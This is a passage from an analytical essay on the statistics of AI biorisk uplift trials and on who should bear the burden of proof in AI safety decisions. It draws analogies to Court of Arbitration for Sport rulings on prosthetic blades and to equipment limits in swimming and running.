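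The trial was also too small to detect anything but a large effect. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. With groups this size and a control rate of 6.6%, that is about 15 percentage points, so AI would have had to raise completion to roughly 22%. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement and so detects it a little more easily. They calculated a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12% and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%.

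Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. That trial would cost about $8 million at Active Site's cost per participant.

### Setting a margin first

To show that an effect is too small to matter, researchers choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, before seeing the results. They then check whether the whole confidence interval falls below it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for studies of dangerous capabilities. It proposes planning each study to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, instead of the usual 80%.

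For non-significant results, they suggest testing whether the effect is below an upper margin and whether it is above a lower one. If the only worry is that AI helps too much, the first test is enough. The table applies several possible margins to the Active Site result, using the intervals above and the published interval for the ratio of the two completion rates.

| Smallest uplift that would matter | Upper end of the 95% interval | Does the trial rule it out? |
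|---|---|---|
| A rise of 10 points | 6 or 7 points | Yes |
| A rise of 5 points | 6 or 7 points | No |
| Five times the control rate | 2.62 times | Yes |
| Twice the control rate | 2.62 times | No |

A developer could therefore describe the same trial as reassuring or inconclusive by choosing the margin afterwards. The choice of statistical method can also change the conclusion. Tests of this kind conventionally use a 90% interval, whose upper end is 4.9 points with the simple formula and 5.4 with Newcombe's method, so only the first result falls within a five-point margin. Researchers should choose the margin, confidence level and method in advance.

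Ruling out small effects takes a large trial. If the true success rate were 6.6% with or without AI, a trial would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance that its 95% interval would rule out a rise of five percentage points. For a 95% chance, it would need about 640 in each group.

Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect of concern. That could be a sensible margin for a task that hardly anyone can do, but it doesn't work for easier ones. In the Active Site trial, 55% of the control group succeeded at growing cells, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, their success rate would have been only 1.8 times as high. A difference in percentage points avoids this problem and is easier to convert into a number of additional successes.

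The blade dispute shows how much the right margin depends on the decision. The reviewer quoted in *Retraction* used a margin of 0.3% of running speed, because a change of that size would win a top runner at least one more medal in every ten races. The data could not support a claim of no effect by that standard. If the effect of a height change varied between runners with a standard deviation of 2%, a 95% interval as narrow as plus or minus 0.3% would require about 170 runners, far more than the number of elite sprinters who are double amputees.

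The panel, however, was asking whether 15 cm of extra height saved Leeper more than the 1.81 seconds he might lose elsewhere. That is about 4% of his race time, more than ten times the margin that decides medals. An experiment too imprecise to detect a medal-winning advantage might therefore still settle a case like his, if it tests heights close to the ones in dispute.

### The Bayesian reading

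After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues used a Bayesian model to analyse all five tasks together. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible effects, called a prior, and updates it with the data to give probabilities for different sizes of effect. Most readers wrongly think a p-value gives them these probabilities.

For the core work, the model's estimate was that AI multiplied the completion rate by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 78%. For a typical laboratory task of this sort, including ones outside the trial, the estimated ratio was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit.

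The observed ratio for the core work was 0.79, an apparent small loss, but the statistical model estimated a probable gain because it assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and those results raised the estimate for the core work, where nine successes provided little information. The assumption is reasonable, since someone who gets useful advice about cells may well get useful advice about viruses too. But the AI models gave poor advice on assembling DNA, a core task, so AI's effects may differ more between tasks than the pooled estimate suggests.

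The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one they had planned. They say the model probably rules out an effect above 2.62 times on a typical task. The upper end of the ordinary confidence interval for the core work is also 2.62, but the two figures measure different things. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, wrongly describes the 1.4-fold figure as an improvement in step-by-step progress. The figure refers to success on a whole task, and the researchers analysed progress through the steps separately.

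For someone deciding whether to strengthen safeguards, "a 78% chance that AI gave some benefit" is more useful than "not significant". A probability below 95% is not a reason to treat AI as harmless, but 1.32 should not be treated as an established effect either, because the same model gives a 22% chance that AI made no difference or made people perform worse.

### Two trials from 2024

Similar arguments followed the first public trials of AI and biological threats. Those two trials are now of historical interest because the models they tested are long out of date.

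In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biology experts who had PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use a version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for the accuracy of their written answers than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant.

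The dispute was about the threshold for statistical significance. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each needs a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argued that such a strict correction could hide a real effect.

The correction makes a trial much less likely to detect an effect. A trial with an 80% chance at the 0.05 level has only about a 50% chance at 0.005. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same objection to strict corrections in safety research, and recommend publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values with the size of each effect. That seems right, because readers can then apply their own standard. But changing the threshold would not have made the estimates more precise. With about 25 people in each condition, the experts' half of the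 trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations or larger, which is a large effect.

RAND's study, by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest, appeared the same month. Its 36 participants worked in teams of three to plan hypothetical attacks on paper, using the internet either alone or with one of two language models. Experts scored the plans. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than those without AI, and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

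The study had 36 participants, but each team produced one plan together, so there were only 12 results to compare, four for each condition. When two conditions are compared, there are 70 ways to divide the eight scores into two groups of four. Even if every team with a model had beaten every team without one, the one-sided p-value would have been 1 in 70, and only a nearly complete separation could have been significant. The models also kept refusing requests, which may have reduced how much they helped. The study was reasonable evidence that the models of 2023 didn't transform these teams' planning, but it could not exclude a moderate effect.

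### Why the trials are hard to combine

By mid-2026, researchers and developers had published about ten trials comparing people with and without AI on biology tasks, including two by Anthropic with PhD-level biologists. In one, access to Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled scores on a virology task. In the other, 33 people did a written planning task. Those with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those without AI.

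| Trial | Participants | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 experts and students | Written answers | Higher scores, not significant |
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people in teams | Written plans | No clear difference |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory | More successes, not significant |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | PhD-level biologists | Virology task | 1.97 times the score |
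| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Mostly novices | Questions and computer tasks | Much higher accuracy, significant |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 33 PhD-level biologists | Written plans | Higher scores, significant |

The gains are clearest in work on paper or on a computer. The laboratory evidence is limited to two trials with novices. Experienced people are the most worrying group of users, and no published trial measured whether AI helps them with laboratory work.

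Several small trials can together detect an effect that each would miss, but simply adding up their results can be misleading, even for the two laboratory trials. In Active Site's trial, the completion rate was 1.4 points lower with AI. The Los Alamos pilot gave ten people a much easier task, and on the first attempt three of five succeeded with AI and one of five without. Adding these results to Active Site's gives seven successes among 82 people with AI and six among 81 without, which reverses the direction of the result and makes the success rate 1.1 points higher with AI.

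A proper meta-analysis would avoid this error by comparing the groups within each trial before averaging, but the trials would still have to measure roughly the same thing. *From Protocol to Pipette* treats the Active Site trial and the Scale AI and SecureBio study as complementary, because one tests physical work and the other tests knowledge and reasoning. Averaging their results would not give a meaningful estimate of either. The trials also differ in how recent their models were, whether safeguards were on, and how much the participants already knew.

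Reporting every result as a ratio makes studies less comparable than Vaccaro and colleagues argue. They propose it because developers use incompatible tasks, scoring rules and reporting practices, and a ratio has no units. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial, the ratio was about 1.7, but none of the plans was fully workable, so the number of people who could produce a workable plan did not rise. A ratio of scores also depends on where the scale starts. Scores of 5 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 10 give a ratio of 1.25, but the same work marked from 0 to 9 would score 4 and 3, a ratio of 1.33.

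Another problem with the ratio is that it becomes infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro's team would treat this as a warning that AI has given people an entirely new ability, but in a small trial it could easily be chance. If 6.6% of people can do a task without AI, a control group of five will contain no successes about 71% of the time.

Until the trials share tasks and outcomes, listing them side by side is more informative than averaging them. Researchers could make later pooling much easier by publishing each participant's results instead of only group averages.

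### Description or a bound

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, would avoid most of these statistical arguments by not testing hypotheses. They think people vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for formal tests to make sense. They would divide a task into separate segments, let everyone attempt each one, and record the number and type of mistakes as well as who succeeds. They think regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

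Participants' transcripts and notebooks are useful even when a study's main result is inconclusive. In Active Site's study, they revealed that many participants had begun the DNA task with an unworkable plan, which the completion rates could not show. A developer that knows where people go wrong can design better safeguards and better tests.

We need intervals because people vary, and an interval shows how far a result might change with different participants. Developers also need some bound, even a loose one, on how much a model might help when they decide whether to release it. If nobody in a group of five succeeds with AI, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, using a one-sided 95% limit, however carefully the researchers watched. If nobody in a group of 77 succeeds, the limit falls to about 4%.

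The Los Alamos researchers want larger studies, and they suggest that the group with AI be about as large as one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people, which they justify by the need to see successes that happen about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up need not equal the chance of succeeding. Even if the two were equal, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of containing at least one success. Raising that to 95% would take about 300 people.

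A study can both describe what participants did and calculate an interval, as Hong and colleagues did. But a developer who wants to cite a study as evidence that a model is safe needs one large enough to rule out an improvement bigger than a margin chosen in advance.

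## Deciding who must prove it, and how strongly

Few uplift trials will ever be that large, so someone usually has to decide on evidence that doesn't settle the question. Courts handle this by giving one side the burden of proof, meaning the duty to establish a claim, and that side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. They also set a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be. In the blade cases the burden has moved twice, but the standard has always been the balance of probabilities, so a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not.

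### From the federation to the athlete

In 2008 the IAAF accepted that it had to prove that Oscar Pistorius's blades gave him an advantage. It failed because its tests had left out the start of the race, so he could run. If Pistorius had been required to prove that he had no advantage, he probably would have failed too, since the scientists who tested him for his appeal hadn't tested the start either.

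By April 2016, the burden of proof had moved to the athlete. Reuters' *IAAF to decide on prosthesis criteria in June* (2016) described a rule that barred athletes with a mechanical aid from major events unless they could prove that it gave them no unfair advantage. The IAAF was setting up a working group to settle the criteria within about two months.

Two years later, Blake Leeper could not find out what the criteria were. In June 2018 he learned that the IAAF had ruled four of his times illegal because he had not shown that his blades gave him no advantage. In August he wrote to ask which tests he had to take, what result would count as a pass, and who would judge it. The IAAF replied the following April that there were no specific tests or benchmarks, and that he should send whatever evidence he thought sufficient. Its letter also set out a seven-step application process, written at the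 IAAF's request by experts at the University of Queensland who later gave evidence against him.

### Why the panel moved it back

The Court of Arbitration for Sport panel first had to decide who must prove whether the rule's burden of proof was valid. It followed two earlier cases, brought by the runners Dutee Chand and Caster Semenya over rules on who may compete as a woman. Under those cases, an athlete must first show that a rule discriminates, and the federation must then show that the rule is necessary, reasonable and proportionate. The rule on mechanical aids applied to everyone, but hardly anyone except disabled athletes needs such an aid. The panel called this indirect discrimination and required the IAAF to justify the rule. It did not accept Leeper's claim that the IAAF had written the rule to keep disabled athletes out.

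The IAAF first invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that anyone who wants an exception should have to prove it will do no harm, and that officials should resolve any doubt against them. The panel replied that the principle concerns threats to human health or the environment, where people may have to act before science has established cause and effect. The panel thought it might apply to horse doping but saw little use for it in a dispute about prostheses.

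The panel had more sympathy for a comparison with medical exemptions, which let athletes take a banned drug for a health condition. The athlete must show, on the balance of probabilities, that the drug is "highly unlikely" to improve their performance beyond its level in normal health. The panel accepted that the same reasoning could cover a runner who needs blades. But it had seen nothing to suggest that the drug rules burdened disabled athletes more than others, as the rule on aids clearly did.

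The IAAF also pointed out that the athlete controls the evidence. The panel did not find this very persuasive, because the IAAF could use race results, which made up a large part of its case against Leeper. If an athlete refused testing without a good reason, a tribunal could count the refusal against them.

But the panel was struck by how much the rule required. An athlete had to prove the absence of an advantage, using expensive measurements ranging from acceleration to oxygen use, and had to estimate how each would differ on intact legs. The Queensland experts thought that even Alena Grabowski's study was too narrow. They suggested that Leeper should have recruited Olympic-level runners, fitted them with devices that matched his blades, given them time to train, and timed them over 400 metres with and without the devices. The panel remarked that he was apparently supposed to arrange and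 pay for all this. Leeper had free help, but many athletes would not, and some who had no advantage would be unable to prove it.

The IAAF had no settled procedure either. For a new running shoe, the athlete sends in the specifications, and the federation tries to finish any closer examination within 30 days of receiving samples. Leeper waited more than seven months for a decision on his blades, and the IAAF skipped the last step of its own process. The IAAF had the burden of proof under another of its rules, which banned any "technology or appliance" that gave an advantage, and it could not explain why the burden should be different for a blade.

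The panel therefore struck out the words that put the burden on the athlete. Leeper still lost, because the panel found that World Athletics had proved its case. It gave him the benefit of the doubt on some points. For example, the evidence on how he ran bends was mixed, so the panel assumed that the blades slowed him there. This didn't change the outcome, because the panel thought the blades' length gained him several seconds.

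The panel observed that a party with no measurements of its own would not usually be able to prove an advantage. The IAAF could because its experts had the raw data from Grabowski's tests, which both sides accepted as sound. Leeper had provided those data because the IAAF had told him that he had the burden of proof. If the burden had been on the IAAF from the start, he would have had less reason to take the tests, and the IAAF might have had too little evidence to stop him.

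His second application, for shorter blades, also failed, even though the federation had the burden of proof throughout. World Athletics announced that its review panel considered that burden met.

### A long jumper and an undecided study

Markus Rehm, a German long jumper, lost his right leg below the knee at 14. In 2014 he won the national championship against able-bodied athletes, but the German athletics association kept him out of the European Championships after a study of his blade. He helped start a second study, which reported in May 2016 that a blade was a disadvantage in the run-up and an advantage at take-off. The researchers said they could not state that his blade "does or does not provide him with an overall advantage".

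Germany's Paralympic committee told the IAAF that the study showed no advantage. The IAAF replied by quoting that sentence. An undecided study would have helped Rehm if the IAAF had borne the burden of proof, but in 2016 the burden was his. In July he met the IAAF's general secretary and agreed not to seek a place at the Rio Olympics. No tribunal ruled, and Rehm had another reason to wait, because the IAAF had offered him a seat on a working group that would propose a rule change for 2017. Still, this is the clearest case in athletics where the burden of proof mattered because the science was undecided.

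By the time Markus Rehm tried to enter the Tokyo Olympics, the burden of proof was on World Athletics. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Markus Rehm v. International Olympic Committee (IOC) & World Athletics (WA)* (2021) records that experts on both sides agreed his prosthetic blade lengthened his jump. Rehm's expert, Wolfgang Potthast, put the gain at 49 cm, and World Athletics' expert, Peter Weyand, put it at 40 cm. At the Rio Olympics, 41 cm had separated first place from ninth.

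Potthast still thought that the blade might slow the run-up, but he could not say by how much. The sole arbitrator had "no doubt" that World Athletics had met its burden of proof. The lack of a figure for the run-up therefore hurt Rehm twice, even though the burden had moved from him to World Athletics in between. Once the federation had proved a large gain in one part of the jump, he needed evidence of a loss elsewhere to offset it.

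The arbitrator may have been more certain than the evidence allowed. The rule calls for comparing Rehm with how he would jump on two intact legs, but both figures came from comparing him with seven other jumpers. Some of the difference could come from his own skill at take-off, though the experts thought the blade's low weight and curved shape probably explained it. The ruling would have gone against him anyway, because his longest jump that year came at an event that did not count for Olympic qualification, and his association had nominated him only on condition that no other German jumper lost a place.

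### The rule in force

The arbitrator complained that World Athletics had made no visible progress on a proper procedure in five years. World Athletics adopted one the following March. Its *Normativa de Ayudas Mecánicas* (2022), the Spanish text of its regulations on mechanical aids, divides the work that the old rule had left to the athlete. This version was still current in World Athletics' *Book of Rules* in 2026.

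Athletes must apply before they use a blade, normally 24 weeks before their first competition, and must cooperate with testing. Without permission they can still enter most events, where organisers list their results separately, but not the Olympics or the World Championships. If World Athletics refuses permission, it must prove on the balance of probabilities that the blade gives an overall advantage. It pays for the tests it requests and the athlete's agreed travel to them, and the athlete pays the other application costs.

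The regulations also contain presumptions, which decide a case unless someone produces evidence against them. World Athletics presumes that a double amputee has no overall advantage in a running event if they stand no taller than their maximum allowable standing height. It presumes the same for a single amputee who takes off from the biological leg in the long jump. Neither presumption would help Leeper, because both pairs of his blades made him too tall, or Rehm, because he takes off from his blade.

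This arrangement is better than either of the earlier ones. The athlete has to supply the facts that only they have, the federation has to pay for most of the science and prove its conclusion, and easy cases need no new study.

### Restricting a model because nobody can rule out the danger

AI developers have adopted the precaution that the panel rejected. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule this out the way it had for every earlier model.

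That followed from Anthropic's policy, which required the company to show that a model was far enough below the threshold or act as though the model had crossed it. In legal terms, Anthropic had put the burden of proof on itself and made restriction the default. The safeguards included filters that blocked a narrow range of dangerous requests, and tighter security against theft of the model.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as having High capability in cybersecurity, again because it could not rule out that the model had reached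 the threshold.

By late 2026 these classifications had become routine. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that OpenAI treated all three of its July models as High in both fields, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both of its November models were over the High threshold in biology. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra over the higher Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A precaution that a company applies to every new model no longer distinguishes one model from another. It works like a presumption of danger, and the practical question becomes whether the safeguards are good enough.

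Developers have not always chosen precaution, however. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this conclusion was becoming harder to support. It relied partly on a small survey of its own staff. A tribunal would probably have given the survey little weight because the respondents worked for the company that had to prove the claim.

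### Setting the standard by the cost of mistakes

A simple calculation helps explain why precaution can be a poor argument for restricting blades but a good one for restricting AI. Let p be the probability that something is dangerous. If officials restrict it and it is harmless, they impose a needless burden, C. If they allow it and it is dangerous, the loss is L.

expected cost of restricting = (1 − p) × C

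expected cost of allowing = p × L

Restricting is better when the second figure is larger than the first, which happens when

p > C / (C + L)

If a needless restriction and a missed danger are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the balance of probabilities. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

In Rehm's case, the two possible mistakes were almost equally harmful. The Olympic long jump had 32 places, and the last belonged to another German, Fabian Heinle. Wrongly excluding Rehm would unfairly keep him out of the Olympics, and wrongly admitting him would do the same to Heinle. Excluding a disabled athlete arguably does extra harm because it adds to a wider pattern of exclusion. If we put the harm of wrongly excluding Rehm at 3 and that of wrongly admitting him at 2, officials should exclude him only if the probability that he has an advantage is above 60%.

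The panel in Leeper's case did not reason this way, because it treated precaution as a principle for health and the environment, but the calculation supports its conclusion. The calculation also shows a weakness in the IAAF's argument. The IAAF's rule used the balance of probabilities, so it excluded a runner when the probability of an advantage was about 50%, whichever side bore the burden. A precautionary rule would have excluded runners at a much lower probability, perhaps 10%. Moving the burden mattered mainly because it determined who had to pay for the research and what happened when nobody had done any.

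With AI, taking unnecessary precautions can do much less harm than missing a real danger. Anthropic's filters inconvenienced some legitimate users, including biologists with innocent questions, but most people would never notice them. An attack that killed thousands of people would be far worse. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a probability that its model was dangerous, but even a small one could have justified the precautions they took in 2025.

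The same probability may not justify a stronger measure. In this invented example, a missed danger always costs 99.

| Measure | Cost if needless | Restrict if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| Filter a narrow set of requests | 1 | 1% |
| Offer the model only to vetted customers | 10 | 9% |
| Withhold the model | 60 | 38% |

If the probability is 5%, the developer should add the filter and release the model. "We could not rule it out" may therefore be enough reason to add a filter, but a developer needs better evidence to withhold a useful model for a year.

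The table assumes that all three measures work perfectly. Suppose instead that a filter costs 1 whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevents only a fifth of a harm worth 100. It saves 20 if the model is dangerous, so it is worth having only if the probability of danger is above 5%. If the filter prevented all of the harm, that threshold would be 1%. Weak safeguards therefore need stronger evidence of danger to justify them, although people often defend them as a cheap precaution.

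A more serious objection is that nobody knows L. If C is 1, and one person puts L at 99 and another at 9,999, their thresholds are 1% and 0.01%. No uplift trial could convince the second person that a model is safe enough to release without the filter. If imagining a large enough disaster can justify any restriction, measurement becomes pointless. Part of the answer is for C to include all the harm the restriction does, which may include delays to medical research. People also have to say how much help from AI they consider dangerous. The statistical analysis of Active Site's laboratory trial gave a 78% probability that AI helped at all, but p should be the probability that it helps enough to matter, which is lower.

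I would not trust the formula to give a precise answer.

 Its main use is to make people state which mistake they fear more, and by how much, before they argue about the evidence.

### Who has to prove what in AI

Company frameworks mostly put the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer also decides whether it has met that burden. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the safeguards on a model rated High are sufficient, and the company's leaders make the decision. No one in this process has the job of finding fault with the developer's evidence, as the Queensland experts did with the other side's study.

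A company can also change its own burden of proof. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, dropped an earlier promise to hold back whenever the company could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports in which it argues that the overall risk is acceptable. It still has to make that case, but failing to do so no longer automatically stops a release.

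California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) does not require developers to prove that a model is safe. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. To penalize a company for breaking these rules, the state's attorney general must prove the violation in court, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. If a company follows its framework and the evidence about a model is inconclusive, the Act does not prevent the model's release.

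New York came closer to a rule based on how dangerous a model is. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though the state would still have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

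The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires more of developers who sign its safety chapter. They promise to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they set in advance and a margin for uncertainty, and they must explain this judgment to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is binding. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has capabilities that could pose systemic risk. This presumption is much like those in athletics, and the developer may present evidence that its model is an exception.

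| Rules | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| World Athletics, since 2022 | The federation must prove an advantage | The athlete may use the blade |
| Anthropic's policy in May 2025 | The company must show that the model is below the threshold | Stronger safeguards apply |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | The state must prove that a developer broke its duties | The release can go ahead |
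| EU code of practice | The developer must judge the risks acceptable, with a margin | The developer should not proceed |

### When the developer cannot prove it

The panel's objection to making an athlete prove a negative applies to AI developers too. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one novice in 10,000 could do something terrible with a model, a developer would need a trial of about 30,000 novices in which nobody succeeded. The result would cover only the tasks, participants and ways of using the model that the researchers had tried, so a critic could always suggest another test, as the Queensland experts did.

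A burden of proof that nobody can meet amounts to a ban, or to a permanent duty to apply safeguards. A permanent duty may be reasonable if the safeguards are cheap, but lawmakers should then impose it openly instead of demanding impossible proof. If they want evidence to affect the decision, they have to say beforehand what would be enough, as World Athletics does for shoes. Developers can also try to prove a claim that is easier to test, such as that a filter blocks dangerous requests, rather than that no one could ever misuse the model without it.

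The panel's concern about cost applies much less to AI. Leeper was one athlete facing an international federation, whereas a leading AI company can easily afford a trial like Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million. A university laboratory that publishes a small model might not be able to. SB 53 accounts for this by placing its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

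### When the critic cannot prove it

Putting the burden on critics has the opposite problem, because they may never see the evidence they need. Outsiders can test a public model with its safeguards on, but they need the developer's permission to test it without them or to examine a model before release. In Leeper's case, the panel was unpersuaded by the argument that one side controls the evidence. That argument is much stronger for AI because only the developer has its internal test results and the records of how people use its model, whereas anyone can time a 400-metre race.

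Putting the burden of proof on critics also gives developers a reason not to measure uplift. If a company can release a model unless someone proves it dangerous, a careful uplift trial can only cause it trouble. Leeper's case suggests how much this matters, since the federation won with data he had produced when he thought the burden was his.

As a partial remedy, tribunals can count an unreasonable refusal to cooperate against the party that refuses. Similarly, if a developer refuses to allow testing, a regulator could presume that the model is over the threshold until the developer opens it to evaluators. The EU's AI Office has some of the powers this would need, because it can demand information and access to a model for its own evaluation, which volunteer critics and academics cannot do.

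The World Athletics regulations offer a reasonable pattern for AI, with one change. The developer should produce the evidence, pay for it and let outsiders check it. Cheap safeguards should stay on until the developer has shown that they are unnecessary, so they would remain after an inconclusive result. A government that wants to keep a model off the market should have to show that the danger is likely enough to justify the ban. Someone other than the developer should decide whether either side has proved its case, but under the company frameworks nobody yet has that job.

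## Turning a measurement into a limit

Whoever decides also needs a rule to apply. World Athletics' presumption about MASH lets an official check a double amputee's blades with a measuring tape instead of a laboratory study. Other sports have faced the same choice between judging each case by its measured effect and setting a simple physical limit. AI developers and legislators now use both kinds of rule.

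### Swimsuits

In 2008 and 2009, top swimmers raced in suits that covered most of the body and contained polyurethane, which held them in a smoother shape and reduced drag. They broke 43 world records at the 2009 World Championships in Rome. In response, the swimming federation FINA, now World Aquatics, allowed only textile suits from January 2010. These could run from waist to knee for men and from shoulder to knee for women.

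The men's 200-metre freestyle gives a rough idea of how much the suits helped, because two men swam in the finals both before and after the ban.

| | 2009 final | 2011 final | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Biedermann | 1:42.00 | 1:44.88 | 2.8% slower |
| Michael Phelps | 1:43.22 | 1:44.79 | 1.5% slower |

Biedermann beat Phelps easily in Rome in 2009 and lost to him narrowly in 2011. In Rome, Biedermann wore a newer suit made entirely of polyurethane, while Phelps wore an older, partly polyurethane one. The difference between the two results could have come from the suits, the swimmers' bodies, or two more years of training. To regulate suits by their measured effect, FINA would have had to separate these causes for every swimmer and every suit, which a rule about fabric did not require.

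FINA let the existing records stand. Nobody set another world record in a 50-metre pool until July 2011, and Biedermann's 1:42.00 was still unbeaten after the 2025 World Championships. Manufacturers went back to textiles and competed on tighter weaves, bonded seams and carbon fibres in the cloth.

### Shoes

Nike's Vaporfly running shoe, released in 2017, has a thick layer of light, springy foam around a carbon-fibre plate. Wouter Hoogkamer, Rodger Kram (one of the scientists who had tested Pistorius) and colleagues tested a prototype on 18 runners in a study funded by Nike. The runners used about 4% less energy on average than in two other leading racing shoes, with individual savings of roughly 2% to 6%. Melanie Knopp and colleagues later found a much wider range among seven world-class Kenyan runners, from about 11% worse to 11% better than in a traditional racing shoe. Some of that spread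 is probably measurement error.

If officials banned any shoe that saved its wearer more than 4%, the same pair would be legal for one runner and illegal for another. Runners would also have a reason to perform badly in the test. World Athletics chose physical limits instead. In January 2020 it capped the soles of road shoes at 40 mm and allowed no more than one rigid plate. It later set lower sole limits for track shoes, and since November 2024 the limit has been 20 mm for all track events.

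Records set before the road limit also stood, but runners soon broke them because the limit allowed most of the shoes' benefit. Brigid Kosgei's 2019 marathon record of 2:14:04 lasted until 2023, when Tigist Assefa ran 2:11:53 in a legal shoe that weighed under 140 grams. The rule did not restrict foam or weight, so manufacturers had built soles just under 40 mm thick with better foam and made the shoes lighter.

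The limit on plates may matter less than the limit on thickness. Laura Healey and Hoogkamer cut through the plates of some Vaporflys and found that runners used only about half a percent more energy in the cut shoes, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment was small, and a cut plate may still have some effect, so the result doesn't show that plates are useless. But a physical limit works well only if the rule-makers guessed correctly which feature produces the advantage.

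### Three kinds of limit for AI

| Limit | When the answer is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measured uplift, such as five times the control score | After weeks of work with participants | Small samples and slow results |
| Benchmark score, such as matching the average expert | Soon after the model exists | May not track what people can do with the model |
| Training compute, such as 10²⁵ operations | Before training begins | Doesn't measure ability at all |

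A compute threshold is the closest equivalent to a limit on sole thickness. Engineers estimate the training compute of a standard language model as

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A developer can calculate this before spending any money on training, without anyone having to agree on a counterfactual.

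A limit on training compute has the same weakness that shoe companies exploited. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability, a model just under the limit will be as capable as one that used to need almost twice the permitted amount. Training compute also doesn't include what users gain from tools added later. It is therefore a sensible way to decide which developers must test their models, but a poor way to decide whether a model is dangerous.

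Benchmark scores at least measure something the model can do, but once models approach a perfect score, the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most of the publicly described multiple-choice biorisk tests had rapidly reached this point.

Anthropic's results also show that benchmark scores can correspond only loosely to uplift. Anthropic set its threshold for the Virology Capabilities Test at the expert average of 22.1%, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed by early 2025. Yet in a trial with people, Sonnet 3.7 raised scores by a factor of only 1.53. On a separate set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts on 18, while the more capable Claude Opus 4 beat them on 17. But in the same kind of trial, Opus 4 raised people's scores by a factor of 2.53.

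A score near a threshold can also cross it for trivial reasons. Anthropic uses 0.80 as the threshold for a notable score on a long virology task that a model completes by itself. The scores of five Anthropic models are listed below in order of release.

| Model | Score | Against the 0.80 line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.845 | Over |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | Under |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.81 | Over |
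| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.77 | Under |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 | Over |

Nobody thinks the danger rose and fell with these scores. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5's lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps the marking scheme gave credit for, not to a loss of capability. In September 2026, Anthropic announced it would retire another of its benchmarks because it increasingly doubted that a good score meant a design would work in reality.

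### Anthropic's planning trials

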